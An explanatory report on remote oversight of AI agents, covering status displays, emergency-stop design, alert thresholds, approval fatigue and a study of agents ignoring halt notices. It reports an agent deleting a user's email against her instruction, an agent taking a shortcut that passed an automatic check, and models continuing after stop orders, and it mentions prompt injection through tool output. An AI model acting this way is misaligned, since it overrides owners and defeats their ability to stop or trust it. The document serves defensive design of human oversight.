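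The supervisor also needs to see what permissions the agent was given before they left the computer. GitHub's *About remote control* says that a remote user can switch a Copilot session between modes and cancel its current work, but cannot use slash commands. One of these, "/allow-all", gives the agent broad permission to act without asking. Someone may have entered it at the keyboard hours earlier and forgotten.

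The supervisor also needs to know where the agent is running. Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* describes a phone app that opens sessions running either on Anthropic's cloud computers or on the user's own machine. Shutting down the user's machine halts a local session but not one in the cloud. If the two look alike on the phone, the supervisor may ask someone at home to turn off a computer that isn't running the agent.

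Using several devices creates another source of error. Anthropic's *Remote Control* says that the conversation stays in sync across all connected devices, but a phone that has lost its signal is no longer connected and may still show what was happening when the signal dropped. Status displays can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Terminal config* says that some terminals can show whether a Claude Code session is working, waiting or done, but not if the session is running in the background.

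Suppose the phone shows a request to delete temporary files, while the laptop shows a newer request to delete the archive. If the person taps "Approve" on the phone, the harness must not apply that answer to the archive. It can prevent this by giving each request an identifier and rejecting any answer whose identifier does not match that of the current request. This would work like the interlock proposed after Nogales.

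A stop command needs the opposite rule, because it should work even if what the phone shows is out of date. OpenClaw's terminal client applies its stop command to the whole session, so it also stops queued work the client no longer tracks. This may occasionally stop something the person wanted to keep, but that usually does less damage than letting a harmful job continue.

### What a remote display must show

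Woods and Sarter call data available if they appear somewhere on a display, whereas a system's observability depends on how much mental work a person needs to extract the data's meaning. The commands scrolling through Yue's chat were available, but they did not make clear whether the agent had received her orders.

Woods and Sarter recommend displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and let a person recognize trouble at a glance. They also warn against adding a new indicator for every problem, because the person must then divide their attention among them. On a phone, this advice favors a short status at the top of the screen, with the full list of commands below it.

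The status display should show the agent's current mode: whether it is working, waiting for an answer or stopped, where it is running, and what it may do without asking. If the mode changes by itself, for example because a command has moved to the background, the display should alert the supervisor. An icon's disappearance is easy to miss, as the simulator pilots showed.

The display should name the action in progress, its target, when it began and, if possible, how much is done, as in "Deleting email: 140 of 300." A status of "Working" would look the same whether the agent was reading a file or deleting a thousand. The display should also show what will follow, including any queued messages that would start new work after a halt.

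**The age of the information.** The console at Nogales gave no message when it froze, so the pilot had to notice that the numbers had stopped changing. An agent's display can fail in the same way. If the display is 20 seconds out of date and the agent deletes three emails a second, the agent may have deleted 60 more emails than the display shows.

The harness should send a short signal every few seconds, even when nothing has changed. A healthy agent may spend ten minutes on one command, so a supervisor can't tell from the time of the latest action alone whether something is wrong. With these signals, the display can give two times, such as "Last contact 3 seconds ago. Command running for 4 minutes." If the signals stop, the display should show the agent's state as unknown.

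The label beside the text box should change with the mode to show what sending a message will do. It might say "The agent will read this after the current command" or "This will wait until the job ends". OpenClaw's web console already does part of this. OpenClaw says the console labels messages that must wait "Queued behind the current turn". When the console cannot safely interrupt a tool, it explains the delay in text that appears when the user hovers over the message. Phone users usually can't hover, so the explanation should be visible from the start.

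Likewise, if the stop control will end the run but leave a background process alive, the supervisor should see this before pressing it. A short label such as "Stop run (1 process will continue)" would be enough to show that the halt needs a second step.

The display should distinguish between three stages: the phone has sent the stop command, the harness has accepted it, and the agent has stopped. A button that changes to "Stopped" as soon as someone presses it shows only that the phone registered the press. During the second stage, the display should name the remaining work, for example "Stopping: waiting for one shell command."

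Signs of activity in a chat are a poor guide to what the agent is doing. In channels that support it, OpenClaw shows its typing indicator as soon as a message enters the queue, but the model may not see the message until much later. The manual warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", whereas a recognized stop command reports its actual outcome.

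The display should show "Stopped" only after the harness or the host computer reports that the run has ended. It should also show the time and list anything still running. If no report arrives, it should show "Stop sent, not confirmed" so that the supervisor knows to try another way of halting the agent.

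## Which controls help a remote person step in quickly and correctly?

A remote supervisor who understands what an agent is doing still needs a good way to intervene. Researchers on automated vehicles have compared several ways for a remote person to help a stuck car. Makers of industrial machinery have focused on a simpler control, the emergency stop.

### Driving a car or assisting it

An automated car sometimes meets a situation it can't handle, such as road works missing from its map, and sends a request for help to a remote operator. In remote driving, the operator steers and sets the speed, usually with a wheel and pedals. In remote assistance, the car still drives itself and the operator helps with a decision, for example by marking points for the car to pass through, approving a path it proposes, or indicating that an obstacle it has detected isn't there.

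In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to rate six teleoperation concepts in five situations. The experts read a description of each situation and watched a simulator video, but did not control a car. The table shows how the concepts ranked on average, with 1 as the best.

| Concept | What the operator does | Speed | Low risk from operator error | Tolerance of network trouble | Controllability | Low mental demand |
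|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers and sets the speed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Shared control | Steers, but the car overrides unsafe commands | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path the car will follow | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points to pass through | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | Chooses one of the car's proposed paths | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
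| Perception modification | Corrects what the car has detected | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last three concepts are forms of remote assistance, and they generally did better on everything except controllability, by which Brecht and colleagues mean how well the operator can judge a situation and take countermeasures. The experts pointed out that an operator generally can't change an instruction while the car is carrying it out. Supervisory control has the same drawback. A command that covers more work saves the person effort but gives them fewer chances to correct it, so they need a separate way to interrupt.

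The best concept also depended on the situation. When the car had stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist, the experts preferred to correct its perception. For a left turn across busy traffic, they preferred remote driving, and half of them thought that correcting the car's perception could not solve the problem. They ranked shared control first overall because it works in the widest range of situations. These are the opinions of eight people. They assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, which probably lowered the rankings of both.

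*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of guiding simulated cars through road works with a mouse: choosing from up to three proposed paths, clicking waypoints, or dragging to draw a path. The 23 participants had no experience of remote control. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant tried all 12 combinations of control and number of cars once.

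Participants missed the fewest requests and left cars waiting for the least time when they chose a proposed path. Drawing paths was worst on both measures, and its disadvantage in missed requests grew sharply with four cars. Participants rated choosing a path 82 out of 100 for usability, waypoints 65 and drawing 58.

Part of the difference comes from the number of inputs. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a car through by choosing paths, seven by setting waypoints and ten by drawing. Colley and colleagues did not include network delay in the experiment, but it would probably widen the gap. If the operator had to wait two seconds after each input, the waiting alone would make drawing at least 14 seconds slower than choosing paths.

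The simulation also always offered at least one good path, which a car that needs help on a real road might not. Colley and colleagues therefore suggest using proposed paths by default and waypoints as the fallback. They also conclude that participants were most satisfied with two simultaneous requests, but their data show greater satisfaction with one. The average score was −0.86 with one request and 0.47 with two, and lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction.

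Some participants didn't know about controls that already worked, as happened with OpenClaw's "/stop". One suggested adding an option to drive backwards, which already existed. Another wanted the view to jump to the end of the path, which a single click would have done. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that the system did lack a more important control, a quick way to delete a path and stop a car that was already following it.

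It must also be clear whether the operator or the car is in control. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to map out a remote session and rate 57 pieces of information an operator might see. All four experts who considered remote assistance rated four items as necessary while the operator is helping: the camera video, the car's speed, who has control, and which control mode is active. The experts did not settle whether control should return to the car at the operator's request, at the car's suggestion or automatically.

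Wolf and Diermeyer then had 36 people try a clickable prototype in two versions, one of which showed less information while the car drove itself. Participants took an average of 77 seconds to complete the task with the full version and 65 with the reduced one. Practice may explain the improvement, since everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scene with the reduced one, and a third of them noticed no difference between the two.

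In all three studies, the car requested help and could stand still until help arrived. Someone halting an agent has to interrupt a system that is still working and has not requested help. The studies are therefore a better guide to correcting an agent than to stopping one.

### The emergency stop

Industrial machines usually have an emergency stop, typically a red button on a yellow background. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets out the design principles.

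The stop must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode. An emergency can arise during normal operation as well as after a fault, and the person who sees it may not know what mode the machine is in. However, the stop must not disable other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

A single action must be enough to trigger the stop. A European Commission document on machinery notes that a split-second reaction may be crucial in an emergency. ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the effects. Someone who fears damaging the machine may hesitate, so the designer has to make sure in advance that stopping creates no new hazard.

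The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and start commands have no effect until then. Engineers call this latching. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that latching keeps the hazard from returning by accident. Without it, a colleague who had not seen the problem could press the start button and bring the hazard back.

Resetting the stop must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a manufacturer of these switches, quotes a related rule that the machine's instructions must tell users to look for the cause before resetting the stop. If the reset also started the machine, it could injure someone still inspecting it.

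Agent products have already had some of the gaps these rules are meant to close. OpenClaw's stop command was once unavailable during manual compaction, and Claude Code's Esc key can start queued work immediately after a halt. A latched stop, a remedy borrowed from machinery, would hold that work until the person chose to resume, along with scheduled jobs and instructions from other devices. Logging should continue during the halt, much as fire suppression keeps running when a machine is stopped, because the person will need the record to find out what happened.

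### Stopping by mistake

A control that works in one action is also easier to trigger by accident. In June 2020 an MQ-9 drone crashed shortly after takeoff at Syracuse, New York. Its pilot, on the ground, reached for the flap lever but moved the condition lever, which cut off the fuel. The same kind of lever cut the fuel after a change of consoles on the drone that crashed near Nogales, of which the MQ-9 is the military version. A U.S. Air Force report on an MQ-9 accident in the Seychelles in 2012 also found that the operator had turned the engine off with the condition lever.

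The Syracuse pilot was making a routine adjustment, and the mistake stopped the engine when the aircraft had little height to recover. A confirmation step might have prevented the crash, but it would also delay a pilot who needed to cut the fuel to a burning engine.

ISO deals with this conflict mainly through placement. According to IDEC, the standard calls for designers to put the button where people are unlikely to knock it, and to consider its type, size and shape. They should add a protective shroud only if other measures are not feasible, and the shroud must not make the button harder to use. Before the 2015 revision, the rules for some machinery, including machine tools, did not allow shrouds.

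An app designer could move the stop button away from "Send" and "Approve", which people tap often, before considering a confirmation prompt. Moving the button prevents some mistakes without slowing anyone down, but a confirmation delays the stop. If an agent is deleting three emails a second and the person takes two seconds to answer "Are you sure?", the agent deletes six more.

Whether a confirmation step is worth the delay depends on how much harm an accidental halt would do. Pausing an agent by mistake usually wastes only time, because the run can resume, but killing it may destroy unsaved work. So it makes sense to pause with one action and ask for confirmation before a kill. The harness should also send a notification when the agent pauses, or an accidental tap could leave a job idle for hours. This argument rests on an analogy with machinery and on simple arithmetic, and it doesn't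 apply to a job that would cause harm if it stopped halfway.

### Redirecting, pausing or ending a run

Redirecting an agent suits errors that do little harm, such as saving reports under the wrong file names. Redirection normally depends on an in-band message, so it is a poor first response to an agent that is deleting mail.

Pausing is useful when the person isn't sure whether anything is wrong. When Summer Yue asked OpenClaw what was going on, an effective pause would have let her investigate without losing more mail. This is an inference from a single real agent failure.

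Ending the run is better than pausing it when the whole job is a mistake or the agent's state is no longer reliable. Yue believed that compaction had removed her instruction to wait for approval. Pausing would have preserved the faulty summary, and the agent could have started deleting again when it resumed. To prevent that, she would have had to repeat the instruction before resuming the agent, or end the run and start a new one.

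Deciding whether to redirect or end a run is easier after the agent has paused. *Still Not Solved* (Rea and Seo, 2022), a review of interfaces for remotely operated robots, notes that editing or canceling a command in progress makes the interaction more complex. One strategy it describes is to combine common but complicated commands into a single action, while keeping detailed controls for cases that need them. For an agent, this could mean one prominent "Pause" button that shows options to redirect or end the run once the agent has paused.

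The ROADS results suggest offering ready-made corrections at that point, because typing on a phone is slow. A paused email agent could offer "Keep archiving but stop deleting" or "Leave this sender's mail alone". The person also needs a text box, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may offer only bad suggestions. A remote operator needs waypoints for the same reason, when none of the proposed paths is right.

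Correcting an agent's false belief may also work better than rejecting its actions one at a time. If an agent is treating a real inbox as a test inbox, telling it that the inbox is real could prevent hundreds of wrong decisions. This loosely resembles perception modification, in which a remote operator directly edits a car's model of its surroundings. A correction to an agent is less direct, because it is a message that the language model still has to interpret.

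The harness must then determine whether the correction should also restart the work. Under ISO's principle, resuming would be a separate action, which would give the person time to check the correction. But someone in a hurry might send it, put the phone away and not realize the agent was still paused. The app could avoid this by offering two buttons, "Send and resume" and "Send and stay paused".

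### Where to put the stop and how much it should halt

The case for keeping the stop button separate from the message box is based on one incident, in which Yue's orders to an agent failed, and a few agent manuals in which a message's effect depends on the settings. This evidence can't show how many people a dedicated button would help.

A stop button can cause a mode error if it shares its place with another control. Suppose an app has one button that reads "Stop" while the agent is working and "Send" when it is idle. If the run ends just before a person taps "Stop", the tap will send whatever is in the text box and may start new work.

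Designers also have to decide how much the button should halt. An emergency stop normally covers the whole machine, but IDEC quotes an exception for cases where stopping everything could create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Designers may then divide the machine into sections, but people must be able to see which section each button controls.

A single action, such as deleting a file, is the smallest unit a person can stop. The run continues afterward, so the model may try the same deletion with a different command. Stopping the whole run prevents this but can leave the agent's other runs working. If one run is sorting mail and another is writing a report, a person who can't tell which is deleting files should stop both. This interrupts the report, but stopping only the wrong run would let the deletions continue.

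By analogy with machinery, the broadest stop should be the easiest to reach, and narrower ones should be labeled with what they halt, as in "Pause all 3 runs" and "Pause inbox sorting". OpenClaw's terminal client already stops the whole session, but its developers' choice isn't evidence of what works best for users. The labels go against ISO's advice to leave text off emergency stops. IDEC argues that people recognize red on yellow faster than they read, whatever their language. But on a phone, red may also mean "Delete" or "End call", so color alone would be ambiguous.

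A locked phone makes it harder to keep the stop available at all times. The hypothetical owner in the earlier calculation needed ten seconds to open the app and press stop. With the agent deleting three emails a second, a lock-screen control that took two seconds would save 24 emails. The app could allow pausing without a passcode but require one to resume, approve an action or end the run. Anyone holding the phone could then interrupt the work but not direct it. ISO applies a similar principle to machinery, calling for emergency stops within reach of the operator and anyone else who might need them.

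A phone in a pocket could still pause the agent by accident. A slider may be better than a button for the lock screen because it also takes a single action but is harder to trigger accidentally. The control should also look inactive when the phone has no connection. ISO similarly requires makers of detachable control stations to prevent confusion between active and inactive stop buttons.

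## Will a person who is away notice the problem in time?

A person who isn't watching an agent has no reason to press a pause button on the lock screen until they learn of a problem, either by happening to check on the agent or by receiving an alert. The earlier calculation of how many emails an agent deletes before it stops was based on an assumed 60 seconds for noticing, out of a total of about 105. Researchers have measured how quickly people respond to automated vehicles and how they supervise agents, but most of the people studied were watching the machine or had just received a request for help.

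### Situation awareness

To intervene correctly, a person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the environment and what is likely to happen next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021), by Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, uses Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, comprehension is working out what they mean together, and projection is predicting what will follow. Someone supervising an email agent might perceive that messages are moving to the trash, comprehend that the agent was only supposed to suggest deletions, and project that it will empty the inbox.

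A driver builds up awareness of the situation continuously over a journey. A remote operator who answers a car's request for help hasn't seen what led up to it. Video also gives weaker depth cues than the real scene, and any sound from the car competes with noise around the operator. The operator may have some advantages, such as data from sensors that detect things a human driver can't see. Someone who opens an agent's app after an hour away is in a similar position, because even if the app holds a complete log, they haven't read it yet.

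A person who has been away needs time to understand what is happening. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed. They took 162 seconds on average when the vehicle asked for help but could not specify the cause.

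The same researchers later asked ten drivers to watch road videos and describe what was happening and what would happen next. According to *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the drivers combined comprehension and prediction instead of completing one before starting the other. The study was small and used ordinary drivers, but it supports showing an agent's current and next actions together.

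### Takeover times

Some automated cars ask the person in the driver's seat for help instead of a remote operator. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel or pressing the brake.

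One analysis in the review covered 520 cases from earlier research. The average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Within studies, most drivers responded fairly quickly, but a few took much longer than average. A system that allows only the average time will therefore give some drivers too little time.

These times are best-case figures for someone supervising an agent. The drivers were sitting in the car and got a sound, light or vibration as a signal to act. An agent's supervisor may be asleep or in a meeting, and may get no signal, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions has no reason to ask for help. Touching the brake is also only the start of taking over. Remote operators needed 162 seconds to understand an unexplained problem, and that is probably a better guide to how long a supervisor will take after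 opening the app, although those operators were dealing with vehicles.

Asking earlier helps, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need but get worse when they have far too much. According to one study they cite, drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### How people supervise agents

The largest set of figures on agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

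Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would need more correction. The figures don't include how many turns should have been interrupted, so 9% could be most of the turns that went wrong or a small fraction of them.

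The interruption data are also a poor guide to absent users. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many of the users were probably still at the keyboard. Even at the peak in early January, only about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A timer could alert an absent user to a stuck agent, but the user would usually have to read the agent's work to notice that it lacks technical context.

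*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined individual interventions more closely. At Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups.

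| Group | When they intervened | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Left the agent to finish |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Sometimes returned control to the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently returned control to the agent |

Participants intervened when the agent made a mistake, repeated itself or struggled with a complicated page. Some also stopped it to prevent an error they couldn't undo. Others realized only when they saw the agent choosing that they had left something out of their instructions, such as a preferred brand of toothpaste. Someone who is away would miss that moment and might discover the omission only after the purchase.

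The hands-off group is most similar to people who walk away, but its members could still see the browser. They may have left the agent alone because it was doing well. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the recordings may leave out some of the worst failures.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *'Here, Let Me Help'*, observed 30 people using a web agent for 12 tasks in a laboratory. They distinguish explicit interventions, where the user halts or overrides an action, from implicit ones, where the user gives guidance or prepares the web page without stopping the agent. Counting only halts would therefore understate how much supervision people provide when they are present. A supervisor with only a chat window could still send guidance but might be unable to prepare the page.

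### Approving every step

Requiring approval for each action seems to solve the problem of the owner being away. The agent has to wait, so if the owner notices nothing, the work is delayed but no emails are lost, provided the agent has no way to act without approval. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was meant to work this way.

The objection is that people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe.

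An experiment described in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

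Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind auto mode, which checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making auto mode the default. A classifier also has to let safe commands through, and the experiment did not measure how often it would block them. Still, the 5% catch rate late in a session would have to be many times higher for frequent prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

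Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the harm goes beyond a single session because extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities people need to oversee it. This is a position paper, and the experiment with the testers can't show whether they are right because it measured decline only within one session.

People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans may be rejected because users prefer another approach, not because of safety. The difference is still another reason to batch approvals, as in "Archive 300 newsletters and delete nothing?" The harness would then have to enforce the plan, since the agent might depart from it.

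### Monitoring and stepping in

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather make sure people can see what an agent is doing and intervene when it matters. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people supervise this way.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, doubt that most users can notice a problem in time. They list four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, observation of its work, control over its behavior, and timely intervention. They argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation a person needs to judge when to use them. The user may then take the blame for a failure they had little chance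 of preventing.

In one example, researchers asked five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about half an hour. Live monitoring is harder still, because the person has to interpret the messages while the agents keep working.

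A summary of the result can hide the problem. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's work. Someone checking from a phone would probably have seen a completed task and a plausible number.

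Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues chosen for the task instead of a full log. For a task that involved tracking flies' steps, a scientist in the laboratory plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately when a fly walks, so a person could see at a glance that the agent was analyzing the wrong data. For an email agent, a similar cue might be the number of messages deleted next to the number the owner had approved for deletion. But even a good cue can't reveal every error. If the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the plot could still look right.

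The laboratory's scientists generally examined the agents' work after it was finished, so these cases are better evidence that errors are hard to see than that live monitoring fails. They still weaken the argument for relying on a person who only checks occasionally. Such a person needs the system to choose what to show them and alert them when to look.

### Supervising several agents

One person may also have several agents running at once. Researchers in robotics estimate how many robots a person can tend, a number they call the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots to how long each stays active and how long the person spends interacting with it. In a simple form,

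fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an agent can work for ten minutes before it needs attention, and the person then takes 30 seconds to give it an instruction. The fan-out is (600 + 30) / 30, or 21 agents. But this assumes the person understands each agent's situation immediately. The table adds the times remote operators needed to understand a vehicle's problem, as a rough guide to what might happen with agents.

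| What the person knows when the agent asks for help | Time to understand | Time to instruct | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already understands the situation | 0 seconds | 30 seconds | 21 agents |
| The request gives the cause | 29 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 agents |
| The request does not give the cause | 162 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 agents |

Stating the cause nearly triples the number of agents one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found a similar effect in simulations of drones. Including the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators losing situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only managed exceptions, waiting for the operator to regain awareness cut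 capacity by 36%.

These estimates describe how many machines a person can keep working well, which is different from how many they can stop in time. Neglect time works best when performance declines gradually, but an agent can work perfectly for nine minutes and then start deleting the wrong folder. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more accurate model than the usual ones based on neglect time, but a better average still wouldn't predict a sudden failure.

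Problems may also arise together. If three of the four agents in the last row ask for help at once, the third has to wait 384 seconds while the person spends 192 seconds on each of the others. An agent deleting three emails a second would delete 1,152 in that time. The person should pause all three before investigating any of them. Better still, an agent that asks for help should stop working until it gets an answer.

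### What should trigger an alert

An alert system can miss a real problem, or it can interrupt the person unnecessarily and make them less likely to look at the next alert. Guo and colleagues tested this tradeoff by asking AI models to predict, before each of the web agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. Users had intervened in 37 of the 251 steps in the test. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy rates.

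| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert the user | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Always alert the user | 37 | 214 |

The trained model judged about 85% of the steps correctly, but so did the method that never alerted anyone, because users did not intervene in most steps. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge an alert system. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The test measured agreement with what users did, so a "false alarm" could have been a real mistake that the user missed.

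Even so, Guo and colleagues found that people liked an agent that asked for help selectively. They built the predictions into the web agent, and the 16 people who used it gave it ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original agent had received. However, 12 of the 16 had never used the original, and the ratings measured satisfaction, not how many harmful actions people prevented.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a good detector, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 89% of these but flags 2% of safe actions. In 10,000 actions, it would raise about nine correct alerts and 200 false ones, so only one alert in 23 would be real. If it flagged 0.2% of safe actions instead, nearly one in three alerts would be real. Apart from the 89%, these rates are hypothetical.

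The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed problem would do. If checking an alert takes a minute and the problem would take an hour to repair, an alert is worth sending when the chance of a real problem is above one in 60. For a payment that could empty an account, a much smaller chance would justify an alert. The threshold should also rise with the number of recent alerts, since each false alarm makes the person less attentive to later ones.

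The clearest reason for an agent to ask for approval is that nobody can reverse the action it is about to take. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. The estimate relies on Claude's classifications of the actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so an agent whose job is to send emails would ask far more often.

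Alerts should also cover signs that the agent has strayed from its task, such as deleting more files than the owner approved, repeating the same failed action, or using an account that the job doesn't require. After compaction, the system should at least check that the owner's restrictions are still in force, since Yue believed compaction had removed hers. It could do this automatically and alert the owner only if a restriction was missing.

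The right level of alerts may also change during a job. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype in which a second agent monitors how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user is. When trust seems low, it adds explanations and approval requests, which the user can override. It would also help to monitor whether the user is away, because a person at the keyboard may notice a problem without an alert.

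When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can normally look for a safer method. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. That change should trigger a notification to someone who is away. It also indicates that the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier flagged as risky.

The notification should give the cause and what will happen next, because the person may not remember how far the job had got. A message such as "Deleted 20 emails, but you asked for suggestions only. 280 more planned. Paused." would let them decide almost immediately, whereas "Your agent needs attention" would leave them to investigate first.

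Pausing the agent matters most when nobody reads the notification, since a notification alone prevents no harm while the owner is asleep. A pause limits the damage until they wake up, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If the owner takes half an hour to answer each one, 20 false alarms will hold up the agent's work for ten hours. It therefore makes sense to pause before actions that are irreversible or unusually large, and to send only a notification about small changes that the owner can easily undo. A harness that paused Yue's agent after 20 unapproved deletions would have limited the loss to 20 emails, even if her phone had been in another room.

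## Does an agent stop when it is told to?

Someone who notices a problem often types "stop". This is an in-band stop, so it can fail even when the connection is perfect. The model may not read the message until the work is over, or may read it in time and carry on anyway.

### How the message reaches the model

The harness labels each piece of text it gives the model by its source. The person's words normally arrive as a user message, and the result of a command arrives as tool output.

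The coding assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) adds a user's message before the next call to the model, much as OpenClaw does by default. The coding agent Amp used to hold messages until the end of a turn, but *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that Amp now delivers them at the next opportunity. OpenClaw users can shorten the wait further by clicking "Send now" under a waiting message in the web console, which interrupts the running tool if that is safe and then passes the message to the model. The run continues, so the model still determines what happens next.

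Other software holds the message until the turn ends. GitHub offers a software kit that lets developers build its Copilot agent into their own apps. The kit queues messages by default, unlike Copilot's command-line agent, according to GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK*. A developer can mark a message "immediate", but if the turn ends before the model reads it, the message starts a new turn. A "stop" that arrives late could therefore restart an idle agent, if only to reply.

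Users don't always expect this delay. In a forum thread, *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported it as a fault and learned that it was the intended behavior. Replit's agent processes queued messages automatically only while a project editor is connected on a computer or phone. If someone queues an instruction and closes the app, the agent may never act on it.

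A stop instruction can also arrive as tool output. A server that an agent is using can't write to the model as the user, but it can add a notice to the result of a command. A remote supervisor might do something similar by saving a file called "STOP" in the agent's working folder. But attackers use this route too. In prompt injection, they plant instructions in material the agent will read, so a model has good reason to ignore orders it finds there.

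### Halting a server check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested both routes on a live server. An agent had to check the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. It could run only commands that read information, so carrying on did no damage.

The harness delivered a halt notice after the agent's first or second command. The notice was an instruction to run no more commands, report what the agent had done and return control to its operator. It came as a message in the conversation in half the trials and at the end of a command's output in the other half. Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands. The table includes a later experiment with the same server and task.

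| Model | Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Message | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, later experiment | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later experiment | Tool output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

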